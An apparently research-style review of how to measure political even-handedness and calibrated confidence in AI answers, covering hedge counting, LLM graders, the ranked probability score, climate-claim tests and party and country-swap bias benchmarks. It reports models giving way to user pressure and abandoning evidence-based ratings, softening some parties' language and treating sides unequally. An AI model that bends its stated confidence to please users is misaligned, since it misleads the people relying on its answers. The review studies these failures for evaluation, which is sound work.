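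In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) doubt that any such answer could be fully neutral. A moderate view is still a political position, and declining to take a position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. But neutrality comes in degrees, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, changing the subject slightly, presenting all reasonable views, or taking a side and labelling the answer as slanted. Three apply to a whole system, which could treat all users and comparable topics alike, adapt to each user's politics, or publish its own biases. The last relies on the public being able to choose among many AIs with different leanings.

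They judge that each of these approaches fails on at least one of usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. Presenting all reasonable views, for example, can produce long answers and false balance. The distinction between facts and values helps in choosing among the approaches. Adapting to the user's politics might be tolerable when she asks which charity fits her values, but it would be disastrous when she asks whether a vaccine is safe.

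The Center for Human-Compatible AI defines neutrality by whether people on each side think the AI has represented them fairly. Its proposal, maximum equal approval, would ask people on each side whether each possible answer fairly includes their view among others, even if they disagree with it. The AI should then give the answer with the highest approval rate that both sides share. An answer that 45% of each side approves would beat one that 80% of supporters and 30% of opponents approve. The justification is equal respect for the people, whatever the merits of their views.

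This is attractive for the value part of a mixed question but riskier for the factual part, because people may reject an answer for including a true fact that hurts their case. The center expects answers to stay accurate if the participants care about accuracy, but on a bitter issue many will care more about winning. A developer could reduce the problem by settling the factual part first and asking for approval only of how the answer describes the moral views.

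All of these approaches assume that the AI should not answer the moral question itself, which seems wrong for some questions. If a user asks whether slavery was wrong, an even-handed survey of views would be a moral version of false balance. Hall allows that some principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and Fisher and colleagues exempt universal rights from neutrality. They turned the articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions and counted a direct answer as the right response. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Both models are long out of date, so these results are more useful as an example of the standard than as evidence about current AI.

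It is hard to decide which moral questions have answers that an AI should state. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights covers slavery and torture, but also paid holidays, on which reasonable people differ. It doesn't settle the death penalty either, since opponents think its right to life forbids executions and supporters don't. The most defensible approach seems to be a narrow exception to symmetry for moral claims that hardly anyone now disputes. Anthropic's condition about a lack of "empirical or moral consensus" allows for this. The exception would sometimes lead an AI to state wrong answers, since people in the past agreed on moral views that now look terrible, but treating slavery as an open question would be a more obvious mistake.

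### Disputed definitions

A critic could object that sorting claims into facts and values is political. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) cites research by Robert Brotherton and Lisa Son showing that whether people call a claim a fact or an opinion depends partly on whether they agree with it. If labelers share a political leaning, they may class their own side's values as facts and the other side's facts as opinions. Fisher and colleagues give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a question that a fixed decision tree might handle badly, because people interpret the tree's questions differently.

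"Is the war in Gaza a genocide?" is a hard case. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Some of the disagreement is factual, about what happened and what leaders intended. People also disagree about how much proof of intent the legal definition requires, and whether to use that definition or a looser everyday one. Calling a war a genocide also condemns it, so people who agreed on all of this might still object to using the word.

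The best reply is to divide the question further. An AI can report what investigators have established about deaths and official statements, give the legal definition, explain where the dispute over intent lies, and say which courts and other bodies have reached which conclusions. A scorer can check each of those. To find out whether part of the question is about values, she can imagine two people who accept all the same observations and use words in the same way. If they could still disagree, their disagreement is about values. For example, they would agree on what the death penalty costs but could still disagree about whether murderers deserve to die.

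The line between questions the evidence can answer and those it can't is still not always clear. Putting the legal definition first is a reasonable judgment call. When people from both sides can't agree on how to classify a claim, it may be better to leave it unscored, even though this gives partisans a reason to insist that inconvenient facts are opinions.

Dividing the question also guards against a mistake that an approval survey could miss. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had a small Llama model answer the Gaza question three times and judged the third answer probably the best default, because it gave arguments for both sides. That answer ended with the claim that genocide is not a standard or universally accepted term in international law, although the Genocide Convention has defined it since 1948. Both sides might still have approved of the answer, since the error does not clearly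 favour either of them.

### Testing models on different kinds of question

Liu and Ren built a benchmark, published in July 2026, that covers a similar range of questions. It has 104 items in six categories:

| Category | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy claims | 20 | Military strength ensures peace better than diplomacy does |
| Social phenomena | 15 | How democracy functions in the US today |
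| Personal value trade-offs | 15 | Freedom matters more than security |
| Disciplinary facts | 24 | Why enzymes speed up chemical reactions |
| Contested claims that look settled | 15 | Herpes viruses play a part in causing dementia |
| Aesthetic judgments | 15 | Banksy's street art loses its meaning when someone moves it |

Each item is phrased in five ways: the user asks for the model's take, for mainstream expert opinion, for the model's personal position, or for the range of opinions, or says that the answer is fairly clear-cut and asks whether the model agrees. Eight models answered all 520 prompts in short paragraphs. Two judge models then classified each sentence as reporting facts or others' views, expressing the model's own stance, or doing neither.

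Every model expressed a stance more often when asked for its own position than when asked for expert opinion. Among the sentences that did one or the other, the share expressing a stance rose by 55 percentage points for Google's small Gemma 3 27B but by only 9 for its flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the user simply asked for the model's take, the share was between 27% and 48% for most models. These models almost never used phrases like "I think", so a reader could easily mistake some of those opinions for reports of fact.

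Contested claims that look settled are the most relevant category here. Liu and Ren hold that models should respond to them with calibrated uncertainty, but they published only averages across all 104 items, so their results don't show whether the models did. They call a breakdown by category the most obvious missing analysis, but it would only partly answer the question, because the benchmark measures how much of an answer is the model's own stance. A model that firmly said herpes viruses cause dementia could get the same score as one that firmly said they don't.

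*Polistemics* (2026), a study of how models describe political parties, provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave models vague or contradictory evidence about German and Dutch parties' positions, and the models often answered confidently instead of pointing out the problem. Many of these answers were still correct, probably because the models had learned the parties' positions in training. With newer parties, which they had presumably learned less about, they typically merged the contradictory evidence into a single position. The researchers found only limited differences in how the models treated the parties and concluded that neutrality was not the main problem, so an even-handedness score would have missed most of the problems they found.

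## Turning an answer's wording into a score

A model that merges two contradictory sources into one confident answer has made a mistake that a careful reader can catch. To catch such mistakes across thousands of answers, a scorer has to turn each answer's wording into something she can compare with a reference label, which is a recorded judgment of how confident an answer to a given claim ought to be. The procedure has four steps:

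1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Read how confident the answer sounds about each claim.
3. Compare that with the claim's reference label.
4. Combine the errors into a score.

Suppose a user asks about the death penalty and a model replies:

> Some studies suggest that seeking a death sentence costs more than seeking life imprisonment, but the death penalty clearly doesn't deter murder.

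This reply makes two factual claims. Suppose the reference labels are "firm no", "leaning no", "open", "leaning yes" and "firm yes". The evidence that death penalty cases cost more is strong, so the label for that claim is "firm yes", but the reply sounds more like "leaning yes". The label for the claim that the death penalty deters murder is "open", but the reply is a "firm no". So the reply is less confident about cost than the evidence supports (false uncertainty) and more confident about deterrence than the evidence supports (false certainty).

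The reply is too tentative on one claim and too confident on the other, so a scorer who rated only how sure it sounds overall might find it about right. If she scores the claims separately, the errors are one step and two steps, an average of 1.5. She should also report false certainty and false uncertainty separately, because a developer can't tell from the average whether the model's answers need to be more confident or more cautious.

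### Splitting an answer into claims

A grader who judges a long sentence as a whole can miss the part that is wrong. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example from a collection of scientific claims. One sentence makes three assertions about a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, and its reference label is "refute" because of the third. An automated checker accepted the whole sentence because the evidence supported the other two. When it checked each assertion separately, it rejected only the third.

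Language models can split answers into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. The model had misstated one claim and left out three. But the researchers were checking facts rather than tone, and a model can easily drop a hedge. If it turns "Some studies suggest that death sentences cost more" into "Death sentences cost more", the uncertainty is lost before anyone measures it. A scorer should therefore keep the original sentence next to each claim.

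Splitting also can't reveal what an answer left out. A model could get a perfect score on a question about vaccines and autism by stating only that measles is contagious. Before reading any answers, the scorer can prevent this by listing the claims a good answer should address. If the user asked whether the MMR vaccine causes autism and the model never said, the scorer could record its answer as "open", which would count as false uncertainty.

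### Confidence in the wording, in the model and in the evidence

An answer's expressed confidence may not match the model's internal confidence, which is how strongly the model favours the answer. Researchers estimate internal confidence by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers, or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Either kind of confidence can also differ from what the evidence supports.

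Suppose a model answers the same question 20 times without hedging, saying yes 11 times and no nine times. Its expressed confidence is high, but its internal confidence is low. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) studied this kind of mismatch in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They scored each answer by how decisive it sounds, so a slight hedge lowers the score less than a heavy one.

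Hedges in models' answers are also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. It also found that 64% of hedged answers were wrong, as were 40% of unhedged ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a reader who judged by hedging alone would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

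Internal confidence can also differ from what the evidence supports. A model might give the same false answer all 20 times if its training data repeated a myth often enough. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested how accurately models rate the strength of the evidence on climate change. They took sentences from the IPCC's climate reports, removed the confidence label from each, and asked models whether the missing label was low, medium, high or very high.

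Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the correct label 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three college-educated people with no expertise in climate science and 53.7% for a small classifier trained on similar sentences. Most models' predictions were too high on average, especially for claims labelled low or medium. Some of this is unavoidable, because a wrong prediction for a "low" claim can only be too high. Giving a model more time to reason made it more overconfident.

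Gemini's accuracy rose to 89.3% when it could search for information. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But each test sentence came from a public report that prints the label right after it, so the model may simply have looked up the label. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model with search would judge a question that no panel has already rated.

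Finally, a model's wording can express more or less confidence than the evidence supports, even if its internal confidence matches the evidence. For example, a model might consistently pick the right answer when tested on whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, but tell a user that "most studies haven't found a link" because its developer trained it to sound balanced. The user sees only the wording, so the score should measure the wording. Internal confidence is still useful to the developer, who can change how the model talks if that confidence matches the evidence, or give the model better information if it doesn't.

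### Counting hedges

The easiest way to measure confidence in prose is to count the words that signal doubt or certainty. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list of hedges, such as "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", and a list of boosters, such as "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly". Its program ignores a listed word if "not", "never" or a similar word is one of the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster.

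A count like this is easy to check and gives the same result every time, but it can badly misrepresent people. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, analysed 85 interviews with four public figures, including the investor Ray Dalio. Word counts suggested Dalio sounded more certain in the months when he was gloomier, with a correlation of 0.851. When a language model classified every sentence by its meaning, the correlation fell to 0.206.

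One reason was that the count treated phrases like "never absolutely totally confident" as highly certain, because both "never" and "absolutely" were on Chen's list of emphatic words. The list of hedges included "risk", so the flat statement that smoking raises the risk of cancer would count as hedged. Word lists also miss doubt expressed in other ways. "Historians have argued about this for a century and still don't agree" contains no hedge from either study's list.

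In November 2026, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind audited a model's answers to contested questions. The audit was one of five test cases in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, which describes a method meant to reliably find patterns in how models behave. An auditing model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, looked for topics on which GPT-4o mini, a much older OpenAI model, states disputed claims as settled fact. Sample questions included whether seed oils cause systemic inflammation and what primarily caused the Bronze Age collapse. A program recorded whether each answer contained any hedging words.

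The auditor tested whether more than 33% of the answers on a topic had no hedges. Madras and colleagues chose this threshold because they expect a well-calibrated model to hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time. Their new search method found about 12 topics per run that exceeded the threshold, and nearly all of these findings held up on new questions. When they asked GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits, it made 7.5 suggestions per run, of which fewer than one held up on average.

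GPT-4o mini evidently leaves out hedges on many contested topics, but the two-thirds threshold looks arbitrary. A well-calibrated answer to an open question should make clear every time that the question is open. A lower standard might be reasonable because the count is crude and can miss doubt expressed in unlisted words. But the count also errs in the other direction, since a long answer insisting that seed oils are poisonous would pass if it contained a single "may".

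The audit also looks only for missing hedges, so a model that wrote "perhaps" in every answer, even about whether the Earth is round, would pass. And the auditing model chose which topics to treat as contested, so there were no independent reference labels to compare the answers with.

### Asking a model how sure an answer sounds

A language model can use context that a word list misses. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), for example, researchers told a model to pick out any phrase that expresses confidence or doubt, whatever its wording.

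Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, had three small language models rate, from 0 to 100, how confident each answer sounds. Each model rated each answer three times. From the nine ratings, the team estimated how confident the answer would sound to readers on average and how much readers would differ, because people interpret phrases such as "I believe" differently. The models' ratings quite closely matched human ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025). The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean that both put the statements in exactly the same order.

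The instructions tell graders to judge only tone and hedging, and to ignore anything they know about the subject. Graders are also told to score an answer towards 100 if it firmly points out that there isn't enough information. So "There isn't enough evidence to say whether the death penalty deters murder" should score about the same as "The death penalty deters murder."

This suits Yeh and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare how sure a reply sounds with whether it is correct, using questions with known answers. A reply that firmly says the evidence is insufficient is confident about the state of the evidence. But a scorer who took the 100 as confidence in deterrence would record a careful answer as a serious case of false certainty. She has to ask how confident the answer sounds that a particular claim is true.

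The table shows how five answers about deterrence should score under three methods. The scores are inferred from the methods' instructions, not from tests. The hedge count uses the word list from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*.

| Answer | Hedges counted | How sure the answer sounds (0–100) | How sure it sounds that the death penalty deters murder (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
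| The death penalty deters murder. | 0 | Near 100 | Near 100 |
| The death penalty doesn't deter murder. | 0 | Near 100 | Near 0 |
| There isn't enough evidence to say whether it deters murder. | 0 | Near 100 | About 50 |
| It might deter murder, but that's unclear. | 2 | Low | About 50 |
| I have no idea whether it deters murder. | 0 | Near 0 | About 50 |

Only the last column gives different numbers to the two firm answers that contradict each other. But it gives the same number to three answers that express different kinds of uncertainty, so the scorer has to record the kind of uncertainty separately. "There isn't enough evidence" is about the research, while "I have no idea" is about the speaker, and Yona and colleagues cite evidence that this choice of wording matters.

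Graders can also mistake a rebuttal for doubt. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reproduces grading instructions for the 1-to-5 hedging scale used with Paired Prompts. The instructions count caveats, statements of uncertainty and opposing arguments as hedging. An answer might say that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, then explain where the idea came from and why it is wrong. That answer could score as more hedged than one that only says the vaccine is safe, though many readers would find the rebuttal firmer.

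AI graders don't always agree with people, even on a simple yes-or-no question. In *SCIENCEMETER* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether answers sounded confident and agreed with human evaluators 75.9% of the time. The researchers considered this good enough to use GPT-4o as a judge.

An answer's tone can also affect how a grader judges its other qualities. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that language models judging answers were biased against those with phrases expressing confidence or doubt, while humans marking the correctness of a sample of 100 answers were not. Newer models may be better judges, but it is safer to have the grader only describe how sure the answer sounds and let a formula compute the score.

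### The ranked probability score

The formula uses labels, so someone has to convert the graders' numbers into them. It isn't obvious whether a 70 should count as "medium" or "high", because confidence labels like the climate panel's aren't probabilities. Showing readers the labels and asking which one fits the answer best could avoid the conversion.

Suppose the labels are very high, high, medium and low, and ten people read an answer. Seven say that it expresses high confidence in the claim and three say medium. The answer then puts a probability of 0.7 on "high" and 0.3 on "medium". The ranked probability score compares these probabilities with the reference label:

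RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (Fₖ₋₁ − Oₖ₋₁)²

Here k is the number of labels, which have to be in order. F₁ is the probability on the first label, F₂ is the total probability on the first two, and so on. O₁ is 1 if the reference label is the first and 0 otherwise, O₂ is 1 if it is one of the first two and 0 otherwise, and so on. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

In the example, the running totals are 0, 0.7 and 1. If the reference label is "high", we compare them with 0, 1 and 1, so the score is 0² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.09. The score is 0.49 if the label is "medium", 1.09 if it is "very high" and 1.49 if it is "low". An answer that readers interpret differently can't score 0, which seems right, since some of them must have got the wrong impression.

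If everyone hears the same label, the score is the number of steps between that label and the correct one. This is its main advantage over counting exact matches, which treats "high" and "low" as equally wrong when the right label is "very high". The score is also proper, meaning that someone who is unsure which label is correct does best on average by reporting their real probabilities. But it treats every step as equally serious and doesn't show whether an answer was too firm or too weak, so false certainty and false uncertainty still need separate reporting.

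### A test on 770 climate claims

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) used this score in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, published in March. They took claims from the two latest editions of the US National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires, in which experts attach a confidence label to each main finding. Where a finding combined several claims, a language model split it, and a specialist on the team checked the results. Of the resulting 770 claims, 172 were labeled very high confidence, 415 high, 170 medium and 13 low.

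The team tested 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading chatbots. Each model had to choose one of the four labels for each claim. The researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave to each label, not by the wording of its prose. The study therefore shows how a model rates the evidence, but its answers in ordinary conversation might sound more or less confident.

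They varied how much of the assessment a model was given: the claim alone, the claim with a summary of the evidence, both of those with a section on research gaps, or all of this with the experts' explanation of their confidence. They also varied the user's attitude, which was neutral, flatly opposed to the correct label, sceptical of it, or backed by an appeal to what other researchers had said. Four levels of information and four attitudes make 16 conditions.

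The user always pushed for a label far from the right one, choosing "low" when the right answer was "high" or "very high", and "very high" when it was "medium" or "low". A model that always gave in would get every claim wrong and have an average ranked probability score of about 2.24. Three small models did get every claim wrong when they saw only the claim and the user appealed to authority.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches for four models. All columns after the first are for users who appealed to authority.

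| Model | Claim only, neutral user | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps too | With the experts' explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.9% | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3% when the user appealed to authority. Llama's accuracy barely changed under appeals to authority but fell to 14.7% when the user was merely sceptical. A test with only one kind of pressure could therefore miss a model's weakness.

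Seeing the evidence made Mistral and Qwen much harder to sway, but it made Llama and Gemma easier to sway. The section on research gaps increased that effect in Llama and Gemma. Koneru and colleagues suggest that statements of uncertainty on their own may let a model reinterpret the evidence to fit the user's view. A list of gaps contains reasons for doubt but no indication of how much they matter, and the user has just said that they matter a lot.

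All four models did best with the experts' explanation, unsurprisingly, because it states the experts' confidence in standard terms and so largely reveals the answer. Yet even then, Mistral got 41% of the claims wrong, and Qwen2.5-32B, one of the largest models in the study, got about a third wrong.

Some models also yielded to user pressure while showing little uncertainty. Gemma-3-4B got every claim wrong when it was given only the claim and the user appealed to authority, yet its probabilities stayed concentrated around one label in every condition. Mistral's were much more spread out. An exact-match score would not show this difference, which matters to a developer who hopes to use a model's uncertainty as a warning.

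In the sample prompts, the user ends by asking the model to "rate it accordingly", so a model that complied might have been following an instruction without changing its assessment of the evidence. When a model saw only the claim, the researchers the user mentioned were the only evidence in the prompt, which gave the model some reason to lower its confidence. Neither point excuses a fall to 4.3%, but both make it harder to tell how far the models were persuaded. The study also covers only one subject and single exchanges, and a long conversation might go differently.

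### What a constant answer would score

Mistral, a small model, was right on 52.9% of the claims with a neutral user, slightly less than the 53.9% a program would get by answering "high" every time, because 415 of the 770 claims have that label. Mistral's result looks reasonable only when compared with the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four labels.

Its ranked probability score would also look respectable. It would be one step off on the 172 "very high" claims and the 170 "medium" ones, and two steps off on the 13 "low" ones, for a total of 368 steps over 770 claims, or about 0.478 per claim. A program that spread its probability evenly over the four labels would do slightly worse, at about 0.495. The best approach that ignores the claims is to give each label a probability equal to its share of the test, which scores about 0.371. A model has to score below that to show that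 it can tell well-supported claims from weaker ones.

The ranking changes if each label is equally common, as the last column of this table shows.

| Answer to every claim | Exact matches on the 770 claims | Average score on the 770 claims | Average score if labels were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very high" | 22.3% | 1.031 | 1.500 |
| "High" | 53.9% | 0.478 | 1.000 |
| Even spread over the four labels | – | 0.495 | 0.625 |
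| The 770 claims' label shares | – | 0.371 | 0.749 |

When the four labels are equally common, always answering "high" is right only 25% of the time and scores far worse than spreading probability evenly across them. The program uses the same information as before, and its score is lower only because the mix of labels in the test changed.

This also casts doubt on one of the study's more encouraging results, the apparently complete resistance of its smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, to pressure from the user. The model scored 54.2% on bare claims both with a neutral user and when the user appealed to authority. That is only two or three claims more than a constant "high" would get, so the model may have given nearly the same answer every time, regardless of the claim or the user. Koneru and colleagues say only that it showed limited sensitivity to this kind of pressure.

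The same problem would affect a test of political answers. A model that was firm about everything would look calibrated if most of the claims were well supported, and so would a model that hedged everything if most were open. A fair test needs plenty of claims at every level of confidence, and its results should appear next to the score of the best constant answer. Readers could then see, for example, that a model averaging 0.30 on the climate claims was about 19% better than the 0.371 baseline.

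Testers who can't find enough claims at every level could average the scores within each label and then average those results. That would give "low" as much weight as "high", but with only 13 "low" claims, a few odd ones could change the final score a lot. Scientific assessments are likely to have this shortage because they mostly cover what researchers have established. Anyone who builds a test from them will need to look elsewhere for open questions.

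## Equal standards for both sides instead of equal answers

A calibration score can hide a political lean. If a model's confidence is off by 0.10 on average, it might be off by 0.10 on every claim, or it might be exactly right on claims welcome to the left and off by 0.20 on claims welcome to the right. A claim is welcome to a side if it supports what that side already believes or wants to do. A symmetry test is more likely to detect the lean, but it can also penalise accurate answers. A tester can avoid both problems by comparing the model's errors instead of its answers. By this standard, a model is even-handed if its errors against the evidence are equally large and in the same direction for both kinds of claim.

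Suppose the evidence justifies 0.95 confidence both that human emissions caused the recent warming, which is more welcome to the left, and that nuclear power has killed fewer people than coal per unit of electricity, which is more welcome to the right. A model states the first claim flatly, which readers take to mean 0.95 confidence, but says that nuclear power has "probably" killed fewer people, which they take to mean 0.75. A fact-checker would pass both answers because neither is false, but the second conveys 0.20 less confidence than the evidence justifies. If the model regularly understates the claims one side welcomes more than those the other welcomes, it is biased.

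A single gap of 0.20 is weak evidence of bias, because if a model's errors typically vary by about 0.15 from claim to claim, the errors on two randomly chosen claims will often differ by 0.20. With 50 claims on each side, though, chance would rarely produce an average gap above 0.06. Detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 70 claims on each side.

The tester should word every claim so that the evidence favours it. A negative error then means false uncertainty, and a positive error means false certainty. For each side, she needs both the average error and the average size of the errors regardless of sign. If a model overstates the left's claims by 0.10 and understates the right's by 0.10, the errors are the same size but in opposite directions. If it understates all the left's claims by 0.10, while understating half the right's by 0.30 and overstating the rest by 0.10, both sides have the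 same average error, but the right's errors are twice as large on average. She should also report the overall error, because a model that is off by 0.30 on every claim is even-handed but badly calibrated.

Computer scientists use a similar standard, called equalized odds, for programs that sort people into categories. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) defines it as having the same rates of true and false positives for a protected group as for everyone. *FairBalance* (2021) points out that a perfectly accurate program always meets this standard. Likewise, a model that makes no errors will always pass a test for equal errors, however lopsided the evidence is, but it might not pass a test for even-handedness.

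### Building matched sets of claims

The test needs well-supported findings that are unwelcome to each side. For the right, these could include the findings that humans are causing global warming and that seeking a death sentence makes a case cost more. For the left, they could include the findings that nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal and, in most studies, that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. The tester shouldn't rely on her own sense of who dislikes a finding, but can ask people in both parties which answer they would prefer to be true.

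Each finding then needs a partner from the other side with the same reference label. Otherwise, a model that treats every claim the same way can look biased. Suppose a model hedges every answer by moving it halfway towards 0.5. It would express 0.725 on a claim labelled 0.95, an error of 0.225, but 0.575 on a claim labelled 0.65, an error of 0.075. If most of the left's claims were labelled 0.95 and most of the right's 0.65, the model would seem biased against the left. The partners should also be about equally technical and equally well known, since models tend to be less accurate on obscure subjects.

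The sets should include true claims as well as false ones. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested how models respond to false claims about German parties. A GPT model rejected claims about the far-right AfD more strongly than claims about other parties, even when it knew little about the subject. The researchers attributed this to a general effect of the party rather than to the model's knowledge. A test with only false claims would reward this behavior, but a model that rejects claims without knowing the facts will probably reject some true ones too.

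Psychologists already build sets like this to study people. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* used a "politically equated" set of news items to compare how readily members of each party call news false, and found that Democrats did so slightly more readily.

A model can report more findings that one side dislikes without being biased. Suppose researchers have firmly established 60 findings that the right dislikes and 40 that the left dislikes. A model that reports all 100 accurately will disappoint the right more often, but its average error is zero for both sides. To disappoint them equally, it would have to soften or leave out 20 true findings.

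The same reasoning applies to social media companies, which have suspended conservative users more often. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users' actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* describes a paper in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, who found that conservative users also shared more misinformation. That could explain the suspensions, so whether the policies were fair or biased can't be judged from the unequal numbers alone. Judging that would require comparing users who shared similar material.

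A matched set also doesn't represent ordinary use. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites a finding that over 90% of articles from fake news sites before the 2016 US election favoured Trump. A test with that mix would better measure how often a model repeats the falsehoods people encountered in 2016, but would contain too few false stories favouring the left to compare the sides.

### Evidence that the testers control

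Testers can write the evidence themselves and see how a model interprets it, instead of labelling claims about the world. *Polistemics*, published in July 2026, did this with 485 party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections, taken from official websites that help voters compare parties. For each position, the researchers had a short passage explaining whether the party supported a policy and why. They asked Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 what the party's position was, and told the models to say so if the supplied text didn't contain the answer.

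They then altered the passages in five ways. The table gives the average score of the three models on the German questions.

| Evidence | What the model received | A calibrated answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A passage stating the party's position | States the position firmly | 97% |
| Noisy | The same passage among four irrelevant ones | States the position firmly | Within 1 point of clear |
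| Counterfactual | The position of a distant party under this party's name | States the position in the text | Within 1 point of clear |
| Absent | No passage | Says the evidence is missing | 86% |
| Vague | A passage rewritten to avoid taking a position | Says the text is unclear | 85% |
| Contradictory | Two passages with opposite positions | Reports the conflict | 80% |

Three smaller models from other companies graded the answers using yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer committed to a definite position or mentioned the limits of the text. Fixed rules then turned the majority's description into a pass or a fail. For example, committing to a definite position passes when the evidence is clear and fails when it is absent, vague or contradictory. The graders therefore didn't have to decide how confident an answer should be. However, their instructions specified what kind of evidence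 the model had seen, which may have influenced their descriptions. The researchers also didn't check the grades against human ones.

The models scored 98% on impartiality, which covers praise, criticism, loaded language, softened rhetoric and party opinions presented as fact. They scored 85% on calibration. On contradictory evidence they scored 80%, which is an average of impartiality, calibration and faithfulness to the text. If impartiality stayed near its usual level, the other two must have averaged well below 80%. GPT and Qwen often just adopted the position in the first passage. Claude tended to mention both passages without fully covering either.

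With clear evidence, the German parties' scores all fell between 94% and 99%, but the gaps between parties grew when the evidence was worse. Averaged over the conditions, the best-treated party scored 4.7 points above the worst-treated one for GPT, 8.3 points for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. The biggest gap came with no evidence, when Qwen scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others, mostly because it answered from memory. This fault is fairly mild, because Qwen nearly always stated that the text was missing before it answered, and 79% of its answers from memory across all the parties were right.

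To test whether the parties' names caused the gaps, the researchers replaced them with labels such as "Party A". When the evidence was clear, this mainly affected how much GPT toned down the parties' language. GPT had softened the AfD's language the most, and hiding the names helped the AfD the most. When the evidence was vague, most parties' scores for faithfulness and calibration rose slightly, but those of BSW, a new party, clearly fell under GPT and Qwen. In the Dutch results, the models ranked in the same order and the gaps between parties were smaller, but removing the names did not reduce the softening.

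This is close to a test of equal errors, because it compares each party's results against a known state of the evidence. It also shows how comparing only left with right can miss unequal treatment. The models' softening of rhetoric varied most for the AfD and Die Linke, which are at opposite ends of German politics, so averages for the left and the right could look similar even if a model treated both ends worse than the centre. But the benchmark reports how often answers passed, not how large the errors were. It also tests only whether a model can report what a party says, which a model could do perfectly and still be wrong about whether the party's factual claims are true.

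### Swapping the countries

In *Poli-Bias* (August 2026), Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues tested whether AI models apply equal standards to both sides, without deciding what the right answer was. They wrote 61 scenarios involving possible violations of international law and swapped the countries. In one version of a scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians, and in the other, Ukrainian forces do the same to Russians. Everything else is identical, so the legal analysis should be too. Seven open models classified the acts, rated their severity, and argued for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers and gave up to 3 points for differences in each of five areas, for a total of 0 to 15: loaded language, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame.

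A raw score is hard to interpret because a model rarely writes the same answer twice. The researchers measured this inconsistency by changing only the opening line of a prompt to "Please consider the following scenario". On a sample of the scenarios about hostile countries, that change produced an average score of 2.54, while swapping the countries produced 3.78. About two-thirds of the apparent bias was therefore ordinary inconsistency. Anthropic's even-handedness score doesn't control for this, so some of its failed pairs may also be due to chance.

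The main results instead use pairs of fictional countries and pairs of real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as the control. Every model was less consistent about hostile countries than about the control pairs. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. A second grader from another company ranked the models almost identically. Hiding the countries' names from the graders barely changed the size of the scores but weakened some of the apparent favouritism, such as for Israel over Iran.

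Some of the remaining inconsistency came from accurate knowledge. In one scenario, Saudi Arabia drops a 2,000-pound bomb on Yemenis. When the researchers reversed the roles, Qwen3.5-397B objected that Yemen's forces can't carry out such an attack. The objection applies to only one version, so it counts as unequal treatment. Qwen3.5-122B disputed the premise for only one country in 22.3% of pairs about hostile countries. Its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27 when the researchers left out pairs with disputed premises. Telling the models to assume the stated facts were true also reduced the scores of both Qwen models and of MiniMax-M2.7.

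Abboud and colleagues argue that the difference still isn't harmless, because two users who ask about the same act get different analyses. Their objection is fair when the user has asked for a hypothetical, but otherwise a model should correct a false premise even if only one side's version contains it. A swap test works best when the facts are interchangeable, and most political claims are not equally true when the sides are swapped.

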